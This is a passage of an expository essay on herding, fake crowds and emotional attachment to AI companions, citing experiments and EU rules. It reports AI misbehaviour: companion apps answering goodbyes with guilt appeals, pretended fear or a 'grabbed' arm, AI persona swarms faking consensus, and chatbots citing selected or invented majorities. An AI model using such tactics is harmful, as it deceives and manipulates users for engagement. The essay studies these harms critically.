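The first person has only his own research, so he follows it. The second also follows her own research, because even if it contradicts his choice, the evidence is balanced. Both choices therefore reveal what each person found. If both chose A and the third person's research favors B, she has two findings for A and one for B. The odds are then 7 to 3 that A is better, so she should choose A. But she would have chosen A whatever her research showed, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

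The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the worse fund is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5 per cent

Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the share to about 25 per cent.

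Each person still gains by following the cascade, which is right 84.5 per cent of the time, while their own research is right only 70 per cent of the time. But the group loses, because a cascade of a hundred choices contains no more information than the two that started it. If all hundred people published their research, the majority would almost certainly be right. Cascades also break easily because they rest on so little information. One published finding in favour of B is enough to make the next person's own research affect their choice again.

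Now suppose the company that sells B, the worse fund, invents two customers who chose it. The first real customer believes they are real, so she chooses B whatever her research shows, as does everyone after her. If two real customers had chosen before her, she would have chosen B about 22 per cent of the time.

If she thought there was more than about a 17 per cent chance that the seller had planted both customers, she should follow her own research. That would protect her from planted customers, but she would also ignore genuine crowds.

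### Songs and comments

Real crowds are harder to study because nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit would be a hit again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got round this by releasing the same songs to several separate groups. The 14,341 participants, mostly users of a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

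In every world with download counts, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less so, than among people who saw no counts. Success also became less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

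Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how a small false signal affects later ratings. For five months, they randomly altered comment ratings on a news site similar to Reddit, in an experiment covering 101,281 comments. According to MIT News, a comment with a falsely raised rating was 32 per cent more likely to get a favourable vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Falsely lowered ratings had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

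The effect of raised ratings appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT or general news. Part of the effect was a real change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little sign that the false votes merely attracted people already inclined to vote favourably.

These were low-stakes decisions, and people could judge for themselves by hearing a song before downloading it or reading a comment before voting on it. The saver will not know for years whether she chose the right fund, so she has more reason to rely on other people and is less likely to notice if they were wrong.

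### Rankings by popularity

A recommender system that ranks items by past clicks creates the same loop as the second music experiment. Items at the top get more clicks, which keep them there. Salganik and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simple list, but commercial systems also use each user's history, so the effect may be much larger or smaller on a real platform.

AI agents now read such rankings too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reran the music experiment with 13 language models in place of people. Each agent had an invented personality and saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs. It picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had.

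The counts pulled recommendations away from the agents' independent choices in every model. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as among the human participants when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked. When the songs were ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did in all 13 models. The crowds of agents were also worse than the human crowds at correcting themselves. A 2022 reanalysis of the original data had found that people's downloads matched song quality more closely as they accumulated.

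The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and had to pick exactly four songs. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ranked. The claim that shopping assistants will pass such errors on to their users is still a forecast. If they do, the user will get one recommendation and may never see the crowd's choices that influenced it.

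### Several agents agreeing in one conversation

An AI company can also simulate a crowd within the conversation. Social.AI, one of the products described in *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), lets one person interact with dozens of AI agents.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of agents affects people's opinions when the arguments stay the same. About 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, knowing that they were AI. When the agents disagreed with them, people's opinions moved 0.51 points towards the view of three agents on a six-point scale, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent. Five agents had no greater effect than three, and some people moved further away from the five agents' view. The difference between one agent and three was clear on only one of the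 two topics. Participants also reported more pressure to agree with a group, so knowing that the agents were AI did not remove normative influence.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions faster and further when all three agents opposed them than when only one did. The changes were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. This suggests that participants treated agreement among the agents as evidence, although three opponents also make more arguments than one. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination and held more firmly to their original view.

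Neither experiment could show whether following the agents made people more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan prediction tasks with known answers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People with three advisers did better than those with one on two of the three tasks, but people with five did no better than those with three.

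The table shows how often people who had started with the right answer kept it when most of their three advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 21% | 60% |
| Defendant will reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Person wants a second date | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser therefore helped people keep their correct answers, much as one ally did in Asch's experiments. But yielding to a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these advisers had different strengths and their agreement was evidence that they were right. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people's beliefs became more accurate when their network included an AI.

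Three agents running on the same model don't provide independent evidence, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Agents may also copy one another. All six leading models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) moved towards a stated consensus, particularly when it was close in meaning to the answer they already preferred.

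A company might instead add an agent that plays a fellow customer and is gradually persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested this in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, with 480 people in Japan and a chatbot that promoted healthy eating. People's stated intentions changed more when the AI peer was persuaded than when it resisted, but not significantly more than when there was no peer. The evidence was clearer that a sceptical peer made the chatbot less persuasive.

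### Coordinated fake personas

People on social media may not know that the members of a crowd are machines. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared aim and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Because each persona writes differently, older methods that look for copied posts may miss a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms could create a "synthetic consensus" by spreading the same view through many communities, so that people mistake one operator's message for the independent opinion of thousands.

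The comment-vote experiment and the experiments with groups of agents support parts of this argument. The effect on elections is a forecast, which Schroeder and colleagues say depends on how platforms are designed and run. The best-known precedent, Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, is weak evidence for it. Research they cite found that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the operation's content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. But the operation also failed to reach most users, and cheaper posts do not guarantee a larger audience.

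*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) also found that bots had little effect on Reddit users. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave users awards worth a dollar, either from an account that looked human or from one that said it was a bot. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group, awards did not make people post more or increase the response to their later posts. When the bot said the award came from a lottery, people posted less over the next 12 hours. This is only a limited test of the swarm argument, since each recipient got only one award and the bot was identified as a bot.

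### One adviser for many people

If a million savers ask the same model the same question, they may all buy the same fund without knowing about one another. This can have the same result as herding, but it is not herding, because none of them is following the others.

If 1,000 savers each consult a different, independent adviser, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a bad fund, about 100 savers will get bad advice. If they all consult one model that has the same chance of error and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10 per cent chance that everybody does. The average number who get bad advice is the same, but the worst case is much worse, particularly if all 1,000 later try to sell at once.

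Some of the conditions for herding already exist. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites an Investing.com survey in which 62 per cent of investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that two models gave similar advice overall, but that a model's recommendations varied when the researchers repeated a question, which would make clients' choices less uniform.

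Using models from different companies may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. More capable models may therefore share the same mistakes even if they copy a visible crowd less, as Hashemi and colleagues found. All the evidence in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* comes from simulated markets, so a real sell-off caused by uniform advice remains a prediction.

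### True, selected and invented majorities

A chatbot can also tell a user what most people choose. Suppose the company's records show that 35 per cent of customers the saver's age hold the fund, and that 70 per cent of customers who asked the chatbot about the fund hold it.

If she asks what people like her do, the first figure is a fair answer, but it is weak evidence about what she should do because it doesn't show whether those customers also expected to need the money within three years. On Klenk's account, quoting even this figure would be manipulative if the company did so only because it raised sales, without caring whether it gave her a reason to buy.

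"Most customers who ask me about this fund choose it" is also true, but it misleads her. People who asked were probably interested already, and the chatbot may have recommended the fund to them, so the figure may partly reflect the chatbot's own influence. To weigh the figure properly, she would need to know who was counted and what they had been told. If knowing this would make her disregard the figure, the chatbot is unfairly using an apparent majority in place of a reason.

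An invented majority is plain deception, and it can work. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 people a music market with the songs' real popularity reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered. The study didn't involve chatbots or savings, but if enough savers believe a chatbot's claim that most people their age have bought the fund, the claim may be true by the time someone checks it. An assessor therefore needs the figures from the day the chatbot made the claim.

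## Emotional attachment to AI systems

A chatbot can also influence the saver through her attachment to it, which leads her to give its advice extra weight even without praise or a crowd.

### What attachment is

Attachment theory began as an account of infants and the adults who care for them. It holds that people are born with a system that distress sets off, and that makes them seek out someone who seems protective. Psychologists later applied the theory to adult relationships, and then to pets, celebrities and objects. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion chatbots show its four standard signs:

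- They try to stay close to the companion, for example by keeping the app open while they work.
- They turn to it for comfort when they are upset.
- They are distressed if they lose it.
- It makes them more confident elsewhere, much as a parent's presence lets a toddler explore a room.

De Freitas acknowledges that the last sign has the least evidence. The first three make up the everyday meaning of attachment and distinguish it from several things that look similar.

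Suppose the company replaces the saver's chatbot overnight with one that gives better financial advice. If she liked the old one, she might be disappointed for a day. If using it was a habit, she would still reach for her phone at eleven, but another app could take its place. If she only trusted it, she would want to know whether the new one was as accurate. If she was attached, she would miss the old one even after finding that the new one was better.

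Emotional attachment to a chatbot partly resembles the one-sided bonds people form with celebrities, which psychologists call parasocial. A viewer can grieve for a television presenter she never met. Unlike the presenter, a companion chatbot replies to what its user says and may remember details such as her sister's name.

De Freitas and three colleagues tried to measure the difference between attachment and liking. They asked users of Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, how they would feel about losing it or other things they were fond of, such as a favourite brand, car or game character. The users expected to mourn Replika more than any other technology, though less than a pet, but they did not expect to be much more disappointed by its loss. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who were asked about closeness ranked the chatbot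 below every human relationship, so the Replika users' bond is probably unusual.

### Losing Replika and GPT-4o

How people react to losing an AI companion is stronger evidence of attachment than how they expect to react. Researchers can hardly take away someone's closest companion to observe this, but companies have done so when changing their products.

In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. Many users treated the change as the death of their companion, according to research described in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to rebuild their companion's character on a different service, and others grieved for it as dead.

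OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but it provoked a similar reaction. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. One student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

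Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the protest's hashtag, #Keep4o, over nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and in 13 per cent the writers said they depended on it for work or other tasks. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) covers only the first 48 hours and reports attachment in 38 per cent of English posts and 78 per cent of Japanese posts. The two English figures differ partly because the studies used different periods and criteria.

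None of these figures measures how common such grief was among GPT-4o's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to join a public argument, and some may have exaggerated for effect. But the reactions varied as attachment theory predicts. De Freitas and his co-authors compared Reddit posts from before and after each change, and found more sadness and signs of poor mental health after Replika's change than after OpenAI's. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as a partner or confidant were the most likely to long for its return.

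### When a bond is out of proportion

Grief shows that a bond is real, but it is not evidence that the bond harms anyone. Calling an attachment disproportionate requires a standard, and the obvious candidate is the strength of the feeling.

Suppose a widower of 78 talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening and would be heartbroken to lose it. His daughter rings on Sundays, and he still goes to his bowls club. He is very attached to the chatbot, but the conversations mostly fill time he used to spend in silence. The attachment would become a problem if he gave up the bowls club for it. Some evidence suggests that arrangements like his can help. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in that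 half, but the robot also restored daily routines, so company may not have been the only cause.

Another example is a fifteen-year-old girl who chats to a companion for twenty minutes a day, says she would be "a bit sad" if it disappeared, and has told only the companion about the bullying at school. Her attachment is much weaker than the widower's but more worrying, because nobody else will notice if the chatbot responds badly. De Freitas cites audits which found companion apps often reply inappropriately to users who mention depression, anxiety or self-harm. She is also at an age when people learn how to confide in friends.

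The third person has several close friends and has used the same companion chatbot for two years. When an update changed its personality, she cried for a week, but nothing else in her life suffered. Her friends found her grief absurd because the chatbot had never cared about her, though people also grieve for houses and fictional characters. Their objection would be stronger if she believed the chatbot loved her, because her grief would then rest partly on a mistake.

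It is therefore more useful to judge these cases by what the bond has displaced, and whether another person would notice if something went wrong, than by the strength of the user's feelings. The term "emotional reliance" follows this approach. It means depending on an AI system for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other people, and developers now score their models for it. The saver feels almost none of the widower's devotion, but she would rather not discuss a £20,000 decision with her sister, so the chatbot has already displaced someone in one important matter.

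This standard is harder to apply than a measure of feeling, because a transcript may show how warmly the widower talks to his AI companion but not whether he still answers the phone on Sundays.

### Features that encourage attachment

De Freitas argues that companion chatbots produce especially strong attachment because they combine the advantages of pets and friends. Like pets, they are always available and never judge, whereas friends are sometimes busy, tired or critical. They also approve of what the user feels and seem to understand a story about a bad day at work, which a pet cannot follow.

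A persona gives the user a specific character to become attached to. Memory makes the relationship seem continuous and makes leaving harder, since a new companion would know nothing about the user. Disclosure also brings people closer, and when one person confides something, the other tends to do the same. A 12-week study of 25 Replika users, cited by Wu, found that their relationships with the chatbot developed in broadly the same gradual way as relationships between people. A chatbot can speed this up by telling the user about an invented worry.

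A companion's claims to have feelings may also make a user feel responsible for it, for example if it says it was lonely while she was away. De Freitas distinguishes this wish to give care from attachment, which is about receiving it. For a user who feels both, leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested several of these features by changing how strongly a model sought a relationship. As a language model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, *v*, that went with friendly, humorous and confiding replies and with claims of feelings or experiences. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state, *h*:

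*h* → *h* + λ*v*

Researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that differed in a warmth parameter, λ. The model was cold and formal at λ = −1, behaved normally at λ = 0, and was warmest at λ = 1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

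People who used a warm version of the model felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points better understood, than people who used a cold version. People who discussed personal matters scored 9 points higher than those who discussed politics on a measure of reliance that included wanting to talk to the model between sessions and acting on its advice.

Participants noticed the memory, but surprisingly, it had almost no effect on most outcomes. One reason may be that people can mistake warmth for memory. Even without stored history, participants rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Memory might also matter more after two years of use than after twenty short conversations.

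The effect of warmth on attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28.

The study also found that people could want a model more while liking it less. In the first session, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of all participants as wanting their model more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one person would be added to that group for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discussed personal matters.

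These trends in ratings over a month are far from showing addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people knew the study was ending. The researchers also let participants choose to say goodbye to their model, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to a model only once, but on average participants were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones. The evidence that warmth deepens attachment therefore comes mostly from people's reports of their feelings.

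### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Appeals to stay are easier to study than the other features because they come at a known moment, when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

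They then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
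| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent, the figure most often quoted. Including Flourish lowers it to about 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and writing as though the companion had physically stopped the user from leaving.

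De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these companies earn more when people stay longer, whereas Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. That contrast suggests a commercial cause but does not establish one. Users write the characters on Character.AI, and a possessive reply may suit a fictional boyfriend. The audit also does not show whether any company asked for these replies or its model learned them in training. The replies can be manipulative in either case under definitions that do not require intent.

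To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

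| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

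Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint about "one more thing", and anger led people to answer several of the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75 per cent of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many kept replying out of politeness. One person, whom the chatbot had just "grabbed", offered to come back after eight that evening.

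The hint was the most effective tactic and made people no more likely to say they would quit. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep it. An extra minute and a half matters little on one evening, but it can add up if an AI companion uses the same hint every night.

The participants had used the chatbot for only fifteen minutes, so the result did not depend on attachment. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. De Freitas expects appeals to guilt to affect attached users more strongly because they have more to lose, but this is still a prediction.

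### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Many people turn to an AI companion because they are lonely, and in the short run it helps. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after the conversations than before them. The drop was larger than the roughly 4 points they had expected. According to De Freitas, who worked on the research, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. People said they felt heard. But the relief did not accumulate from day to day.

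Longer experiments have found little lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Neither loneliness nor social health differed significantly between the groups. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, warm models briefly improved people's mood, but after a month people's emotional and social health was no better with warm models than with cold ones. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

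*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports somewhat better results for Flourish, the wellness app that never pressed users to stay. In a six-week randomised trial with students at several universities, loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students who had the app. They also gained more of a sense of belonging. The effects were tiny, but they suggest that a chatbot need not compete with a user's other relationships.

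*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which was run with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

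On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the season or the holidays might have caused both.

At equal levels of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic, but less dependent. All of these differences were small. Matching people by use also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because people with the engaging voice chose to spend 6.2 minutes a day on it, against 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was keener than most of the text group, so she is not a fair match for an average user of the engaging voice.

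For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Software blocked more than thirty of the most popular assistants.

Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change noticeably. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness persisted among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later.

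This study provides the best evidence that everyday use of AI can displace human contact, but it provides little evidence about AI companions. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. All participants had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that the most attached users would probably have refused.

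For a lonely person, the most important comparison may be between a chatbot and another person. In an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues, which De Freitas describes, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. But lonely people with nobody to text cannot choose a person over a chatbot.

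### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned people to voices and topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk. The trial therefore did not prove that heavy use causes loneliness, although people often cite it as proof.

Heavy chatbot users can be more likely to be lonely than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 people out of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40 per cent of them become heavy users, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. There will be 120 lonely heavy users and 140 others, so about 46 per cent of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 24 per cent of the remaining people.

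Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which removes much of this problem. The adjustment does not account for changes during the study, such as when a participant's partner moves out in the second week and the participant then becomes lonelier and talks to the chatbot more.

Longer studies face the same difficulty in establishing the direction of cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later. People with heavier use at the second survey had lower well-being, and most of that link was explained by their spending less time with others in person. Companions may have displaced friends, but it is equally possible that people who had lost touch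 with friends turned to the chatbot, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of companion users, found that heavier users had smaller social networks, and left the direction of cause open for the same reason. It found no direct link between session length and loneliness.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on a survey by the youth organisation Young Life in 11 countries. More than a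 third of young people had an AI companion, and most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Use among adults is almost as common. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) estimates that 27 per cent of American adults who are online make significant emotional or social use of AI. A third of the people Kirk and colleagues recruited for their trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before it began, but only 4 per cent did so daily, and most used general chatbots. These surveys all measure use, which is much more common than attachment, and they would not distinguish the girl with one confidant from the woman with several close friends.

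### Whether adults may choose such bonds

Defenders of companion chatbots say that adults should be as free to love a piece of software as they are to devote themselves to a pet, a religious order or an unsuitable partner. Users know what the software is and find it comforting, and the trials give little reason to think that a month of short conversations does them serious harm. Some users say that it does them a great deal of good, and in one survey that De Freitas cites, 3 per cent of Replika users said that the app had helped to prevent them from killing themselves. Defenders argue that taking companions away because other people find them sad would be disrespectful, and cruel to users who have nobody else.

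The public is more sceptical. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help. But adults are free to choose their relationships whether or not most people approve.

Whether emotional reliance on an AI companion is a problem depends partly on whether the user chose it freely, and a companion can change what its user wants. Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that after 28 days of five-minute conversations about personal issues, people's preference for seeking support from other people had fallen by 10.3 per cent and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent. They argue that many people never decide to seek emotional support from AI but come across it while doing something else. *AI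 emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people's preferences shifted towards AI even when they had not chosen to talk to it.

This worry has limits, because human friendships also change what people want, and someone who discovers that a chatbot listens well may simply have learned something useful. The change is more troubling if the chatbot makes other people seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a longer study, describes an effect of this kind.

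A more serious objection is that although the user chooses the bond, a company controls the companion. The company decides what the companion remembers, how it talks, what it costs and when it is discontinued. Clients also become attached to paid therapists and carers, but an employer cannot change a therapist's personality overnight, and professional rules forbid her to exploit a client's affection. Many GPT-4o users objected to this lack of control. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. In September 2025, while GPT-4o was still available, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had safety reasons for this and described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend had no say in the switch.

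Control also affects the price. Suppose the widower pays £8 a month, and the company raises this to £25. Someone who merely liked the app would compare it with its rivals. If the widower left, he would lose a companion that has stored two years of stories about his wife, so he pays. The company could read his renewal as proof of satisfaction, when he mostly wants to avoid a second bereavement.

This objection justifies restricting what the company may do with the bond, as some laws on companion chatbots have begun to do, but not forbidding the bond itself. De Freitas would let companies keep comforting features, such as availability and sympathy, but have them remove guilt appeals, pretended distress and abrupt changes. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends announcing withdrawals well in advance and running the old and new models side by side for a while. Such rules would take away nothing the widower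 values. They would do less for the fifteen-year-old, who needs another person to know about the bullying however well the company behaves.

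## What laws and checklists require an assessor to show

A European expert group was asking developers about emotional attachment five years before users protested the loss of GPT-4o. Lawmakers have since turned some of the group's concerns into legal duties. The evidence required ranges from a description of a company's precautions to proof that a chatbot distorted someone's decision and was likely to cause serious harm.

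### A checklist without a pass mark

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had warned about manipulation in 2019, published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in July 2020. Organisations use it voluntarily to assess their own systems. One question is whether a system risks "creating human attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating user behaviour". Organisations that see such a risk then state whether they have taken measures to minimise addiction, mitigate manipulation, and deal with harm to users who develop a "disproportionate attachment".

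The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not define "disproportionate", explain how to measure any of these risks, or set a level that would be too high. A company that had once instructed its model to be kinder could truthfully say it had taken measures, even if its companion app answered a third of goodbyes by trying to make the user feel guilty. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the group's requirements.

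*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes a trial of the list on the product recommender of a Norwegian site for second-hand goods. The three researchers, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, did a practice round together, and then each completed the list alone. Two senior employees of the company that runs the site completed it together. An online version of the list turned each set of answers into scores for seven broad requirements.

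Technical robustness and safety scored fairly low in all four assessments, but most of the other scores differed. For transparency, one researcher's answers produced a score of zero, the other two researchers' answers produced scores of about 3, and the company's produced about 4.

The researchers had no documents on the recommender's training data, design, security tests or possible bias. The company had bought the recommender ready-made, so even its senior staff could not answer several of the questions. The online tool had no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. Some of the list's standard advice, such as providing a "stop button", made little sense for a shopping site.

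Tokas and colleagues conclude that the list helps a team discuss a system but does not measure how trustworthy it is. Their information about the recommender was incomplete, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from those gaps, from vague questions or from different values. Staff at a companion app that rents its language model from another company would have similar gaps in their information, and would also have to decide what counts as too much attachment.

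### The elements of the EU ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. To establish a breach, an assessor has to show that every element of one of these bans is met.

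Suppose that when the 78-year-old widower says goodbye, his companion app replies that it is frightened of being alone. He now stays up until 2 a.m. most nights and has given up his bowls club because he is too tired. The bullied fifteen-year-old uses the same app and gets the same replies.

| Element | What an assessor must show | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, (a) only | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The app pretends to be afraid, which makes users feel guilty about leaving |
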